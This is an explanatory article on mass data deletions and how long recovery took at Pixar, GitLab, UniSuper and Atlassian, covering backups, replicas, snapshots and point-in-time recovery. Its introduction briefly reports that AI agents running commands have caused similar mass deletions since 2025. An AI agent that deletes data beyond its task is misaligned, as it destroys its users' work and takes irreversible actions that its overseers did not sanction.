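# Mass deletions by scripts and operators: how long recovery took, and what that predicts for AI agents

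## How deletion, backup and recovery work

A mass deletion removes a large body of data in a single operation, through a command, a script or an automatic process. Some are attacks. Others are accidents, in which an employee, or a program an employee had started, had permission to delete data and deleted the wrong data. The deletion may take seconds or minutes, but recovery can take days or weeks, depending largely on what was deleted and which copies survived. Since 2025, the same kind of accident has also happened with AI agents, which are language models that run commands and call software tools by themselves to carry out a task.

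Four large data losses that did not involve AI agents are documented well enough to compare. Around 1998 someone at the film studio Pixar ran a delete command on the top-level folder for *Toy Story 2* and removed about 90% of the film, according to The Next Web's *How Pixar's Toy Story 2 was deleted twice* (2012). In October 2009 owners of the Sidekick, a phone that kept its data on servers run by the Microsoft subsidiary Danger, lost contacts, calendars and photographs, though Microsoft later recovered most of the data. In April 2022 a script at Atlassian, which makes workplace software, deleted the sites of 775 customers instead of removing an old app from them, according to the company (Atlassian, 2022). In May 2024 Google's cloud service automatically deleted servers that ran core systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because a Google operator had left one field blank a year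 earlier, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

The cause of the Sidekick data loss is disputed, and an operator may not have deleted the data. T-Mobile, which sold the phone, blamed a "system failure" that hit both the main database and the backup, in a statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Sidekick Lives!! Most Data is Said to Be Recoverable*. Customers who sued alleged that the companies had failed to back up the data before an upgrade. *Microsoft and Danger to blame for Sidekick data loss* (2009) reports that their complaint relied on an article that cited an unnamed insider. The case is still worth comparing with the others because losing the backup along with the original makes recovery harder, whatever the cause.

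### What a deletion removes

A computer stores a file's contents on a disk, and an entry in a folder points to them. Deleting the file normally removes only the entry. The contents stay on the disk until the system writes something else in their place, so a specialist can sometimes recover them, but this becomes less likely the longer the machine stays in use.

On Unix systems, the command `rm` can delete a folder along with all the files and folders inside it. The option `-r` makes it descend into every folder below the starting point, and `-f` makes it skip confirmation prompts. In *How Toy Story 2 Was Deleted*, Oren Jacob, an associate technical director on the film, gives the command at Pixar as `rm -r -f *`. How much this command deletes depends on the folder in which someone runs it, so it can remove ten scratch files or a whole production.

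A database stores records as rows in tables, and a single command such as `DROP TABLE orders` deletes a table and every row in it. The database is stored on a volume, often a virtual disk rented from a hosting company. Deleting the volume deletes every database and file on it, and sometimes the backups too. The hosting company Railway, for example, ties a volume's backups to the volume, and Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

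The customer account is the level above all of these, and its data may not sit on any one disk. Atlassian calls its version a site, which contains all the products that one customer licenses. A site's user lists, permissions, settings, product databases and add-on apps are stored on many systems and linked by a shared identifier. Deleting an account can therefore erase a customer's data from dozens of systems that have no disk in common.

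Designers have good reasons to make deletion this thorough. A file left behind after its folder was deleted would take up space where nobody could find it. Customers who delete their data also expect the company to destroy it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, counts destruction within a reasonable time as part of privacy. So a system that deletes an account and everything in it is working as intended, even if an operator or script chose the wrong account.

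### Hard deletes and soft deletes

A hard delete takes effect immediately, and the system offers no way to undo it. A soft delete only marks or hides the data, and someone with the right access can restore it until a waiting period ends. Gmail, for example, lets users retrieve messages from the trash for 30 days. Companies can also keep soft-deleted data where users can't see it, so that a support engineer can restore what a customer has already emptied from the trash.

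Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common waiting periods. Its engineers see little reason to go beyond 60, because people have noticed most hijacked accounts and data problems by then. Waiting takes up storage and delays destruction that the customer may have wanted. But it makes recovery far easier than any other method does, because the data is still in place and undoing the deletion only means removing a mark.

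Soft delete protects only against deletions that go through it. A system can have a trash folder for its users while its maintenance scripts delete data permanently. In Google's experience, the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who were working on deletion code without knowing the existing code well, especially code that processes data in large batches. A new script of that kind can bypass soft delete. Google partly addresses this with lazy deletion, a second waiting period inside the storage system. The application can no longer access the data as soon as it is deleted, but the storage provider keeps it for up to a few weeks.

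### Backups, replicas and snapshots

After a hard delete, recovery depends on copies. A backup is a separate copy of the data from an earlier time, kept so the data can be restored. A replica is a live copy that follows every change to the original, including deletions. Companies often feel safe because they have replicas, but they still need backups to recover deleted data.

Suppose a shop keeps a table of three customers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, on one server, with a replica on a second server in another city. If a fire destroys the first server, the second takes over with all three records. Now suppose Ben asks the shop to remove his record. The operator should type `DELETE FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ben'` but leaves off the `WHERE` clause, so the database deletes every row. A second later, the replica applies the same change. Both servers still work, but the table is empty on both, while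 last night's backup still has all three records.

Replicas protect data against the loss of a machine or a building, but not against a valid command to delete it. Google's engineers call replication a classic but flawed answer when a team is asked whether it has a backup, because a mistaken deletion will probably reach all the replicas before anyone can isolate it.

A snapshot is a record of a disk or database at one moment, often stored on the same system as the original. It keeps data that is later deleted from the original, so it would have saved the shop's three customers. Snapshots are quick to take and restore, but if the whole disk or account is lost, a snapshot stored there may be lost too.

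The longer a copy takes to make, the less often people make it, and the older it is when they need it. In an illustration from Google, a change takes seconds to reach a replica, an export of the database takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of the underlying file system takes hours. Restoring a copy probably takes about as long as making it.

Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, for customers who have switched on each schedule. If a customer notices a deletion ten days late, every surviving daily backup dates from after the deletion. The newest useful copy is then a weekly one, which may be missing up to a week of work from before the deletion. In a study of 19 recovery efforts at Google, the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use.

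The most important property of a copy is independence, meaning that the process or credentials that deleted the original could not also delete the copy. Storing copies in separate locations isn't enough to make them independent. UniSuper (2024) had duplicates in two geographical locations, and the deletion of its subscription removed both, but its backups with another provider survived. A backup that disappears when someone wipes its volume isn't independent either, even if it runs reliably every night.

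Operators can make a backup independent by storing it with a different company under different passwords, or by making it undeletable. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests blocking every request to delete or alter a backup once it exists. The advice is aimed at criminals who destroy backups before demanding a ransom, but the block works just as well against an authorised script with the wrong list of items to delete.

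### Point-in-time recovery

If a nightly backup finishes at 02:00 and somebody deletes a table at 14:00, restoring the backup alone brings the table back but loses twelve hours of work. Point-in-time recovery preserves that work by restoring a full backup and then repeating the later changes from a log.

Most of the machinery is already there. The database program PostgreSQL, for instance, writes every change to a log so that it can repair itself after a crash. If the shop keeps copies of that log, it can replay the log on top of an old backup and stop wherever it likes. Say that an operator drops the table of orders at 14:00. Following the procedures in PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* and MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions*, the manual for another widely used database, the recovery would go roughly like this:

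1. The staff stop the database and set aside a copy of it in its damaged state, since it may hold the latest stretch of the log.
2. They restore the backup from 02:00. The orders are back, but only as they stood in the night.
3. They search the log around 14:00 for the command that dropped the table and note its exact position. A clock time is good for finding the place but risky as a stopping point, because the replay may miss some changes.
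4. They replay the log from 02:00 up to the entry just before that command. The database now stands as it did a moment before 14:00.
5. If people went on working in other tables after 14:00, the staff can skip the one bad command and replay the rest of the log.
6. They inspect the result before letting users back in.

If the log is lost, the shop can only restore the 02:00 backup and loses the twelve hours of changes made since. If only the newest part of the log is lost, the shop loses a small amount of data. This can happen because PostgreSQL archives the log in segments, normally of 16 megabytes, and only once a segment is complete. On a quiet system, a segment can take a long time to fill, so administrators can force a new one every minute or so. A long log also takes a long time to replay, which is a reason to make full backups often.

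The most serious limit of PostgreSQL's method is that it restores everything on the database server together and can't restore only a part. That suits a business with one database. But a company that keeps hundreds of customers' data in the same database can't roll it back for the few who lost data, because all the others would lose their day's work. It has to restore the old copy elsewhere, extract the missing data and merge it back into the live system.

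### The clocks

Recovery time depends on which events it is measured between. In the shop, the deletion command runs at 14:00 and takes less than a second. Customers complain, and the staff find the cause at 14:20. Restoring the backup and replaying the log takes until shortly after 17:00. At 17:30, after a first inspection, the warehouse gets its order list back. Comparing orders with payments takes until 19:00, when the shop reopens to everyone.

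| Clock | What it measures | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Time to delete | From the start of the deletion to its end | Under a second |
| Time to notice | From the start of the deletion until somebody who can act knows about it | 20 minutes |
| Time to first restored service | From the start of the deletion until some users can work again | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Time to full restoration | From the start of the deletion until all users have working service and checked data | 5 hours |
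| Data loss window | The stretch of work before the deletion that the restored copy lacks | None, if the whole log survived |

"Recovery time" on its own means the time to full restoration. The time to delete matters because somebody may be able to interrupt a deletion that runs for several minutes. The data loss window leaves out orders that customers tried to place after 14:00. Those orders had no table to go into and never entered the log, so replaying the log can't recover them.

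Organisations usually set limits for two of these clocks in advance. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines a recovery time objective as the longest that a system can stay unavailable before the harm becomes unacceptable. A recovery point objective is the moment before the outage to which the organisation must be able to restore its data, so it caps the data loss window. An organisation can meet one objective and miss the other. In 2022 Atlassian met its recovery point objective but missed its recovery time objective. Nearly all the data was intact, but some customers waited up to 14 days for it.

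## Stopping the deletion and finding a copy that survived

Staff who discover a mass deletion have to stop it before they restore anything, because a deletion that is still running can remove the restored data too. Then they have to find the surviving copies and choose one to restore from. In 2017 GitLab, which hosts software projects, had only one recent copy of its database, and had it by luck. In 2024 UniSuper had good copies in several places but still needed two weeks to restore all its services.

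### Stopping the deletion

A quick reaction saves more data when the deletion runs slowly. A single delete command can erase hundreds of gigabytes in seconds. A script that works through a long list of customers is slower, and at Atlassian a warning arrived while the script was still running. Stopping a deletion can be as crude as cutting the power to the server, as Pixar's staff did.

Other deletions go on for weeks before anyone notices. In February 2012 Google started using a redesigned program to clear deleted tracks out of Google Music, its music storage service. On 6 March a user complained that the service was skipping tracks. An engineer investigated the next day and found that the program was removing tracks it should have kept. The team switched the program off, then worked out that it had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users, according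 to Google.

Google couldn't leave the program off for long, because other users had deleted tracks themselves and Google had promised to destroy those tracks. But turning it back on before finding the fault would have deleted more music. So the developers looked for the fault while the engineers who ran the service started recovering the lost tracks.

The surviving copies also need protecting, because a replica may be about to apply the same deletion and scheduled clean-up may be removing old backups. GitLab's engineers suspected that clean-up had removed some of their backups.

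### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab stores its customers' code in one system and almost everything around the code, such as comments, bug reports and user accounts, in a database. In January 2017 the database for its public site, GitLab.com, ran on a server called db1, with a replica on a second server, db2.

On the evening of 31 January, a surge in load on db1 made the replica fall behind. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) attributes the surge partly to spam and partly to a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff had mistakenly scheduled the account for removal. The replica needed log entries that db1 had already discarded and GitLab hadn't archived, so the engineers had to rebuild the replica by emptying its data folder and copying the whole database from db1.

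They emptied the folder on db2, but the copying program then hung and gave no useful message. It was waiting for db1 to start sending, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this and the one engineer who knew wasn't there. A colleague who had meant to stop work for the night wondered whether something in the folder was blocking the program. He decided to delete the folder again, and ran the command on db1 by mistake.

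GitLab's staff kept their notes in a public document that night. *Database Incident*, the copy saved by zph (2017), records the command as `rm -Rvf`, which is much like the one at Pixar but also prints the name of each file it deletes. According to an account GitLab (2017) published the next day, the engineer noticed after a second or two that he was on the wrong server, and he had stopped the command by 23:27 UTC. About 4.5 GB of around 300 GB was left.

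Somebody asked whether they could undelete the files. A file that a running program still has open can sometimes be recovered, but PostgreSQL, the database GitLab used, doesn't keep all its files open. The engineers also believed that Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosted the servers, cleared deleted data quickly. They stopped trying to recover the files from the disk and looked for copies instead.

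| Copy | Age at the deletion | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Replica on db2 | Seconds to minutes, in normal running | They had emptied it themselves that evening |
| Nightly export of the database | Under 24 hours, if it had worked | The storage was empty |
| Azure disk snapshots | Under 24 hours, if switched on | GitLab had never switched them on for database servers |
| Automatic snapshot for the test system | Almost 24 hours | Usable |
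| Manual snapshot for the test system | About 6 hours | Usable, but on slow disks |

The nightly export had failed because the database ran on PostgreSQL 9.6 but the export program was version 9.2, which quit with an error. GitLab's software normally chose the right version by looking at the database folder, but the export ran on a different server that had no such folder, so the software defaulted to the old version. Nobody noticed the failures because the mail server rejected the job's error emails, which weren't properly signed, and nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups.

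GitLab hadn't switched on Azure's snapshots for the database servers because it assumed its other backup methods were enough. The snapshots were also slow to restore onto a host in a different storage account, and one such restore had taken more than a week.

That left the two snapshots, neither of which GitLab had made for disaster recovery. Each night at 01:00 an automatic process copied the live database to a test system so developers could test changes on realistic data. On 31 January an engineer who was testing a way to spread the database's load wanted fresher data, so he took an extra snapshot by hand at about 17:20. If he had used the previous night's data, GitLab would have lost almost a day of its users' work instead of six hours.

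Before overwriting anything, the engineers backed up the test database and, by 01:18, had archived whatever remained on db1. They then copied the test database to the live server. To save money, GitLab ran the test system on disks limited to around 60 megabits a second, and it had no way to move the data to faster ones. Copying clearly took up most of the outage, though GitLab's figure of around 18 hours must be slightly too long, because by its own timeline the database was running again at 17:00, seventeen and a half hours after the deletion.

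The copy from the test system was missing the settings for webhooks, the automatic messages GitLab can send to customers' other programs when something happens in a project. The process that fills the test system deletes these settings so that a test can't send real messages to customers. To recover them, the engineers built a second database from the original snapshot, which still contained them, and imported the missing table. They also advanced the ID counters for new records by 100,000 so that a new project couldn't receive the ID of a lost one.

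GitLab.com came back online at 18:14 on 1 February, almost 19 hours after the deletion. It had lost the data written between 17:20 and about 23:30 on 31 January, which GitLab estimated included at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. The code survived because it was on other servers, and GitLab used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form, without their bug reports or discussions.

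### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper manages retirement savings for more than 647,000 members. It ran core systems on VMware Engine, a Google service that provides private clouds, each a group of machines with its own storage, network and management software. UniSuper had recently moved virtual machines there from its own data centres without redesigning them.

In early 2023, Google's operators used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds, because the cloud had to go where there was suitable capacity. They left one field blank, so the system applied a default that nobody knew about, a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but according to Google Cloud, UniSuper got no warning because it hadn't requested this one.

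The UniSuper deletion probably happened on 1 May 2024, although many accounts give 2 May, the day UniSuper first told its members. *Planning for the unplannable* (Wright, 2025) reports that UniSuper's head of information security, Vijay Krishnan, remembered the first alerts arriving at 2 a.m. on 1 May. On 3 May, iTnews' *UniSuper points finger at Google Cloud for lengthy service outage* already described a three-day outage. UniSuper ran its alerting system with a different provider, so the alerts still worked after the deletion.

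UniSuper restored services in stages, according to its *Outage update* (2024). Members could log in and see their balances from midday on 9 May, and could request lump-sum withdrawals online again from 10 May. The mobile app and most other services returned on 13 May. The retirement calculators came last, on 15 May, and UniSuper then declared all member services restored. The first service returned a little over eight days after the first alerts, and the last about two weeks after them. Pension payments continued throughout, as did investment, which ran on systems hosted elsewhere.

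UniSuper lost no member data, according to its *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025). Recovery took two weeks because the deletion had also removed everything needed to use the data. A database backup needs a machine to run on and a network with rules about which other machines may connect to it. The programs that members use must also be able to find the database and log in to it. UniSuper and Google had to recover the private cloud, restore the network and security settings, restore the applications and recover the data, for hundreds of virtual machines.

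About 100 UniSuper staff worked around the clock on the recovery, along with teams from Google and other suppliers. UniSuper hadn't prepared for a loss of this kind. Its recovery plan was out of date, and its staff had never practised a recovery with outside companies, though Krishnan said working with them turned out to be surprisingly easy. The teams tested the systems before letting members in, since a pension fund can do real harm by showing a wrong balance or paying someone twice.

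On 17 May UniSuper was still working through a backlog of members' requests. If a member had asked in writing to switch investments during the outage, UniSuper backdated the switch to when the request arrived, as if its systems had been running. Without the backdating, a member who had asked to leave a falling investment on 3 May could have lost money because of Google's mistake.

### Which backups UniSuper used

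The first detailed public account made the deletion sound larger than it was. On 8 May the chief executives of UniSuper and Google Cloud jointly announced that deleting UniSuper's private cloud "subscription" had removed duplicates in two "geographies", and that UniSuper also had backups with another provider. Readers could easily conclude that Google had deleted everything UniSuper stored on Google Cloud. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, for example, called the backup with another provider the only reason UniSuper could restore its services.

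Compton (2024), in *What went wrong with UniSuper and Google Cloud?*, pointed out that Google Cloud doesn't sell anything called a subscription, and that it divides its service into regions and zones within them rather than geographies. He thought the statement probably described a single "stretched" private cloud. According to Google Cloud's *VMware Engine stretched private clouds*, this kind of private cloud runs across two zones more than 10 km apart and keeps working if either zone fails completely.

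Google's review of 24 May showed that Compton was right on this point. The system had deleted one of UniSuper's several private clouds, and that one ran across two zones in one region. UniSuper's Google account, its projects and its other private clouds were untouched. The review also showed that Compton was wrong to suspect that UniSuper's own staff were largely to blame.

The early statement that UniSuper had lost both duplicates was roughly right, but they were two halves of one private cloud with one expiry date. Like a replica, the second zone did not protect against a mistake that applied to the whole private cloud. The Stack's *Google own-goaled its zone-resilient VMware clusters across three regions* describes another example, in which a faulty update to network settings disrupted stretched private clouds in Australia and Europe for almost 12 hours.

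The accounts of the backups are harder to reconcile. The joint statement credited the recovery to copies held by another provider. Google's review didn't mention those copies. It credited backups in Google's own storage service, in the same region as the deleted private cloud, and "third party backup software", which was made by another company but could have stored its copies anywhere.

The best evidence suggests that UniSuper's backups inside Google and its backups elsewhere both helped it recover. Krishnan said that UniSuper had backups of its core systems with Google and two other providers. iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls* at first emphasised the outside copies, then added a correction in June 2024 because both companies wanted to stress the role of the backups inside Google. After an independent audit, UniSuper called its use of several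 clouds "crucial" for restoring backup images and transaction data. None of these statements gives the share of the data recovered from each place. It is therefore too strong to say that only the outside copies saved UniSuper, but it isn't clear that the copies inside Google would have been enough alone.

This deletion didn't affect the copies inside Google, because the expiry date applied to a private cloud and the backups were in a separate storage service. Those copies might not have survived the deletion of UniSuper's whole Google account, but the copies with other providers would have survived both. The following month, Australia's financial regulator, APRA, wrote to banks and pension funds about this kind of risk, though it didn't name UniSuper. The letter, Bliss's *Security and adequacy of backups*, advised them to make sure that no single person or account could delete both the working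 data and its backup.

Google made three changes, according to its review:

- It withdrew the internal tool. Customers now set up even unusual private clouds themselves, and iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* adds that they would get a warning before a deletion.
- It searched its system database and checked every customer's private cloud by hand for the same problem.
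- It corrected the behaviour that had marked private clouds set up in this way for deletion.

Retiring a faulty tool doesn't cancel the deletions it has already scheduled, so somebody has to look for them. Google had replaced the tool with an automatic process in late 2023, months before the deletion, but UniSuper's private cloud kept the end date that the old tool had given it.

A waiting period might have made the recovery much shorter. Compton explains that VMware Engine customers can delete a private cloud with a delay and undo the deletion until the delay runs out. If the delay is set to zero, the request becomes a hard delete. Google's review lists soft delete among its usual safeguards but doesn't mention a waiting period in this case, and staff had to recover the private cloud without being able to undo the deletion.

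### Choosing between surviving copies

The best copy to restore is normally the newest one made before the damage, because it loses the least work. The time of the damage is easy to establish when somebody empties a server at 23:27. It is harder with a fault like the one in Google Music, which had gone unnoticed for a month. Last night's backup may already lack the tracks that staff want back, so they have to work out when each track disappeared to know which backup to use.

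The next step is to check whether the copy works. Google advises its engineers to check whether a backup is complete or empty, whether they have enough machines to restore it, and whether they depend on something outside their control, such as a storage vault that closes at night. Checking the file size catches the worst failures. At GitLab, an engineer found backup files only a few bytes long. A better test is to restore the copy to a spare machine and look up some records. GitLab now does this automatically every day with its main databases, so its staff should know before an accident whether last night's backup works.

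There may be no time to fully test a backup during an emergency. The snapshot that GitLab used in 2017 was less risky than an untested backup file of the same age would have been, because engineers had already loaded it into a working database on the test system.

Reading the copy also takes time, which staff can estimate by dividing its size by the speed of the slowest part of the route. At 60 megabits a second, 300 GB takes about eleven hours even if nothing goes wrong, and GitLab's copy took longer than that. Faster processors or a better network wouldn't have helped, because the disks were the slowest part.

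Copies stored offline can take longer still. Google had the Google Music tracks on tape, at storage sites away from its data centres. The first recovery needed 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) of data. Staff had to work out which tapes held the tracks, order more than 5,000 of them by truck, clear space in the tape libraries and load the tapes by hand. Although they had practised with the tape system only weeks earlier, users could not play those tracks again until almost a week after Google discovered the loss. Google saved days by fetching the tapes before its developers had found the fault in the deletion program. A team loses little by starting to read a slow copy that it turns out not to need.

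Once GitLab's engineers knew which snapshots they had in 2017, the choice was simple. They took the newer one because copying either would have taken about as long. The choice is harder when the newer copy takes longer to restore. Suppose a shop can restore last night's backup in an hour, or a copy from this afternoon in a day. If it only needs to show customers its catalogue, it can open with last night's copy and add the newer data later. If it takes payments, opening early is risky, because new orders will accumulate on top of old records and someone will have to merge the two. UniSuper considered a similar compromise. On 6 May it told members to expect balances from 29 April at first, with later changes to follow. When 9 May came, it could show them current balances, apart from transactions it hadn't yet processed.

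Staff can also combine copies, but this takes more work, and the pieces may not match if they date from different moments. GitLab took most of its database from the test system and the webhooks from the original snapshot. These matched because the test system's data came from that same snapshot.

After 2017, GitLab built a database replica that deliberately runs eight hours behind, so its data is fairly new and quick to use, and a recent deletion won't have reached it yet. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes how staff used the replica in October 2018, after a user deleted a label from one of the company's own projects. The deletion also removed every link between the label and the project's bug reports and proposed changes.

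The staff first paused the replica so that it couldn't reach the deletion while they investigated. They then removed the delay and set the replica to catch up at full speed and stop just before the deletion, which took 50 minutes. Finally, they exported the label and its links and imported them into the live database, which had kept running. The whole job took 90 minutes from when they started work, and nobody lost anything they had done since the deletion.

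Fetching the 2 terabytes of data from an ordinary backup would have taken about five hours, and the staff would then have had to replay up to 24 hours of the log. At the speed of the disks from 2017, fetching the data would have taken about three days.

This works only if somebody notices the deletion within eight hours. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration*, a set of instructions for its engineers, includes a special procedure for projects deleted less than eight hours ago. After that, the replica has applied the deletion too, and the engineers have to restore the full backup.

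## Restoring hundreds of customers at once: Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian had much better backups in 2022 than GitLab had in 2017. It could restore any database to any point in the previous 30 days, and it tested this continually. When a script deleted 883 sites on 5 April, staff worked out what had happened within 75 minutes, but customers waited between three days and almost two weeks to get their sites back.

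The customers lost Jira, which teams use to track tasks and support requests, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Many also lost Opsgenie, which companies use to respond to faults in their own systems. One company that ran all its customer communication through Jira went back to Outlook, using a different colour for each employee, according to TechTarget's *IT pros lambaste Atlassian communication amid cloud outage*.

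### How the wrong list got through

In 2021 Atlassian built the functions of Insight, an asset-tracking app, into one of its main products. Some customers still had the old separate app, so one team asked another to remove it with an existing script. According to Atlassian, the request listed the IDs of the customers' sites instead of the IDs of the app on those sites.

The interface used for the deletions accepted either an app ID or a site ID. For example, if a customer's site had the ID 42 and its copy of the Insight app had the ID 9001, sending 9001 would delete the app, and sending 42 would delete the site and everything in it. The interface did not check that the ID was correct or warn whether it was about to delete an app or a whole site.

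Colleagues reviewed the script before it ran. They checked which interface it called and how, but didn't look up the IDs. Engineers also tried it on a staging system, a copy of the service without real customers. The site IDs didn't exist there, so the test couldn't show what the script would delete.

The engineers then ran the script on 30 real sites, where it removed only the old app. Staff had collected the IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding, and they were correct app IDs. The trial showed that the script worked, but the next list came from a different request, and nobody had tested any of its IDs. Looking up a single one would probably have exposed the mistake.

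On 12 April, Atlassian's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, published the company's first detailed account, which described another error. TechRadar (2022) quotes his explanation that the script had two modes, a soft delete for everyday work and a hard delete for when legal or other rules required it. He wrote that staff had run it with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs".

The company's full review, published on 29 April, doesn't mention the mode. It attributes the accident to the list and the interface, and describes the result as an immediate deletion. The two accounts are compatible, because the list determined what the script deleted and the mode determined whether anyone could undo it. Customers would have lost access only until staff removed the marks if the list had been wrong but the mode right. If only the mode had been wrong, Atlassian would have permanently deleted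 an app it was getting rid of anyway.

The soft-delete mode might not have protected a whole site. After the accident, Atlassian promised to add soft delete to "all relevant data stores", so some presumably lacked it.

### The 23 minutes

| Time on 5 April (UTC) | Event | Sites deleted, at an even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 07:38 | The script starts | 0 |
| 07:46 | A customer files the first support ticket | About 307 |
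| 08:01 | The script finishes | 883 |
| 08:17 | Atlassian declares a major incident | 883 |
| 08:53 | Staff confirm that the script caused the outage | 883 |
| 12:38 | Atlassian raises the incident to its highest severity | 883 |

Viswanath's post had put the start at 20:12 UTC on 4 April, according to TechTarget, more than eleven hours before the time given in the review. The review's time is more believable because it fits with a first complaint at 07:46.

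The script deleted 883 sites one after another in 23 minutes, or about 38 a minute. If the rate was even, about 307 sites were gone when the first ticket arrived eight minutes in, and the other 576 could still have been saved.

To save all 576 sites, somebody would have had to read the ticket, connect it with the script and stop the script immediately. The script deleted another 38 sites every minute. To save even the last 100, staff had to stop it by about 07:58, twelve minutes after the ticket. They took 31 minutes to declare an incident and 67 to confirm the cause. So a customer's complaint was unlikely to save many sites, even though it came quickly.

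Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script had deleted the sites through a standard procedure. An alarm triggered by 50 site deletions would have gone off in under a minute and a half. If the script had paused at 50 until someone approved the rest, more than 800 sites would have been left untouched.

If the script had deleted Atlassian's own sites first and then stopped for a check, staff could have found the mistake before any customer lost a site. The list must have included roughly 180 Atlassian-owned sites, because the company's early estimate of about 700 affected sites left them out. Atlassian has since promised to try each new kind of deletion on its own sites before moving on to customers in stages.

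### 400 customers, 775 customers or 883 sites

Early reports put the number of affected customers at about 400. Atlassian estimated that from the roughly 700 affected sites it didn't own, allowing for the many that were inactive, free or very small. It later counted 775 using its official definition of a customer. Most of the affected users belonged to the original 400, so the higher count doesn't mean the outage disrupted twice as many people.

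The figures still don't fully agree, because 775 customers couldn't share 700 sites if each had at least one of its own. The 700 was a rough estimate from the first days and may have been too low. The count of 883 sites is the most useful figure for understanding the recovery, because staff had to restore each site.

### Why intact backups weren't enough

Atlassian keeps many customers' data in each database, and the deletion had affected fewer than 0.4% of its more than 200,000 customers, so the company couldn't roll back whole databases. Staff had to extract each affected customer's data from the backups and merge it into the live databases of every system that held part of a site.

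Atlassian had prepared well for other kinds of disaster. If a data centre failed, a standby database normally took over within two minutes. The company could restore a single damaged database or move all its customers to a new environment. It also regularly restored individual customers who had deleted their own data by accident. But it had never automated restoring a large group of customers into an environment that other customers were still using.

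Atlassian's existing procedure for restoring one site had about 70 steps. A few engineers can manage that for one customer, but repeating it for 883 sites would have meant almost 62,000 steps. Atlassian had to write and test programs to do the work before it could restore sites quickly, while hundreds of companies waited.

According to Constellation Research's *Atlassian Outage*, Atlassian claimed at the time to have a recovery time objective of six hours for its top tier of customers. The actual recovery took more than fifty times as long. Atlassian hadn't practised recovering from this failure, though the objective may have been realistic for the failures it had practised.

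### The first method: a new site for every old one

Atlassian split its engineers into two groups. One restored a few sites by hand to find out which steps were necessary, while the other automated the existing procedure to handle many sites at once. On 8 April the company stopped all other changes to its software so that no update could interfere with the restored data or cause a second outage.

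The procedure began by creating a new, empty site with new IDs for each deleted one. This caused a lot of extra work, because many of Atlassian's systems write the site's ID into the data itself and assume it will never change. If a deleted site had the ID 42 and its replacement got 977, the customer's old records still contained 42. After restoring those records to site 977, staff also had to find each 42 and change it.

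The order of work for each batch was roughly this:

1. Create the new sites, with their licences and products, and move them to the right region.
2. Restore the settings, then the users, groups and permissions, and convert them to the new IDs.
3. Restore the main product databases.
4. Reconnect the attachments and convert the data in all the other services.
5. Restore the apps made by other companies and connect them to the new site.
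6. Check each site, then ask the customer to check it.

The other companies' apps were especially hard to restore. Their makers might hold records under the old ID, which Atlassian couldn't convert by itself, so it had to open tickets and coordinate with every app maker for every site.

Most steps had to wait for earlier ones, and engineers kept discovering unexpected dependencies between them. After they improved the process, a batch took about 48 hours. Atlassian was restoring up to 60 sites at a time, so 883 sites made about 15 batches, or 30 days of work if run one after another. Running some batches in parallel would have shortened this, and Atlassian estimated three weeks for the whole job.

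The full wait for a single customer was longer than 48 hours. On 12 April, Viswanath put it at four to five days, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. The difference probably comes from slower early batches and the time sites spent waiting for someone to check them.

### The second method: restoring the old site in place

On 9 April engineers proposed bringing back the deleted sites themselves. They would re-create the missing records in each system with their original IDs, starting with the central catalogue that lists every site. Each site's old records would then already match it, as would the records held by app makers.

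Reusing the IDs removed more than half of the steps. The remaining steps depended less on one another, so different teams could work on the same site at the same time. Engineers started the slowest jobs, such as restoring large databases and lists of users, before their results were needed.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Site | New and empty, then filled from backups | The old site's records, re-created |
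| IDs | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | Just over 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours a batch | About 12 hours a site |
| In use | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

Counting sites exaggerates the improvement. The second method restored almost seven times as many sites in less than half the time, but the sites in the first group had nearly eight times as many affected users on average. A site with three users is probably quicker to restore and check than one with thousands.

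The share of users with working sites gives a fairer comparison. *Multiple sites showing down/under maintenance* (2022), Atlassian's running log of the outage, puts that share at 35% on the morning of 11 April, 53% on the evening of 14 April and 99% early on 17 April. The share therefore rose by roughly 5 percentage points a day at first and then by almost 20, nearly four times as fast.

The new method was not the only reason for that. By 14 April Atlassian had halved the time it needed to check a site, and the next day it reported that it had doubled its batch size. By then its engineers also had more than a week of practice.

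Changing methods mid-recovery was risky because engineers had to rewrite many of the programs they had just finished and test the new process from the beginning, while colleagues kept restoring sites the old way. The first restorations that Atlassian counts under the new method came five days after the proposal. But if the three-week estimate was right, recovery by the old method would have taken until about 26 April, so the change saved roughly eight days.

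Atlassian's review doesn't explain why the engineers hadn't tried this first. They already had a procedure that worked for single sites, and automating it probably seemed safer on the first day than inventing another. The flaw became clear only when they tried to use the procedure hundreds of times.

### Checking the sites and finding the customers

A restored site wasn't ready for use until Atlassian had tested it and the customer had confirmed that the data looked right. As the technical work got faster, these checks threatened to delay the recovery. Atlassian brought in more than 450 support engineers, working in shifts around the clock, to test sites by hand, and other engineers automated part of the testing.

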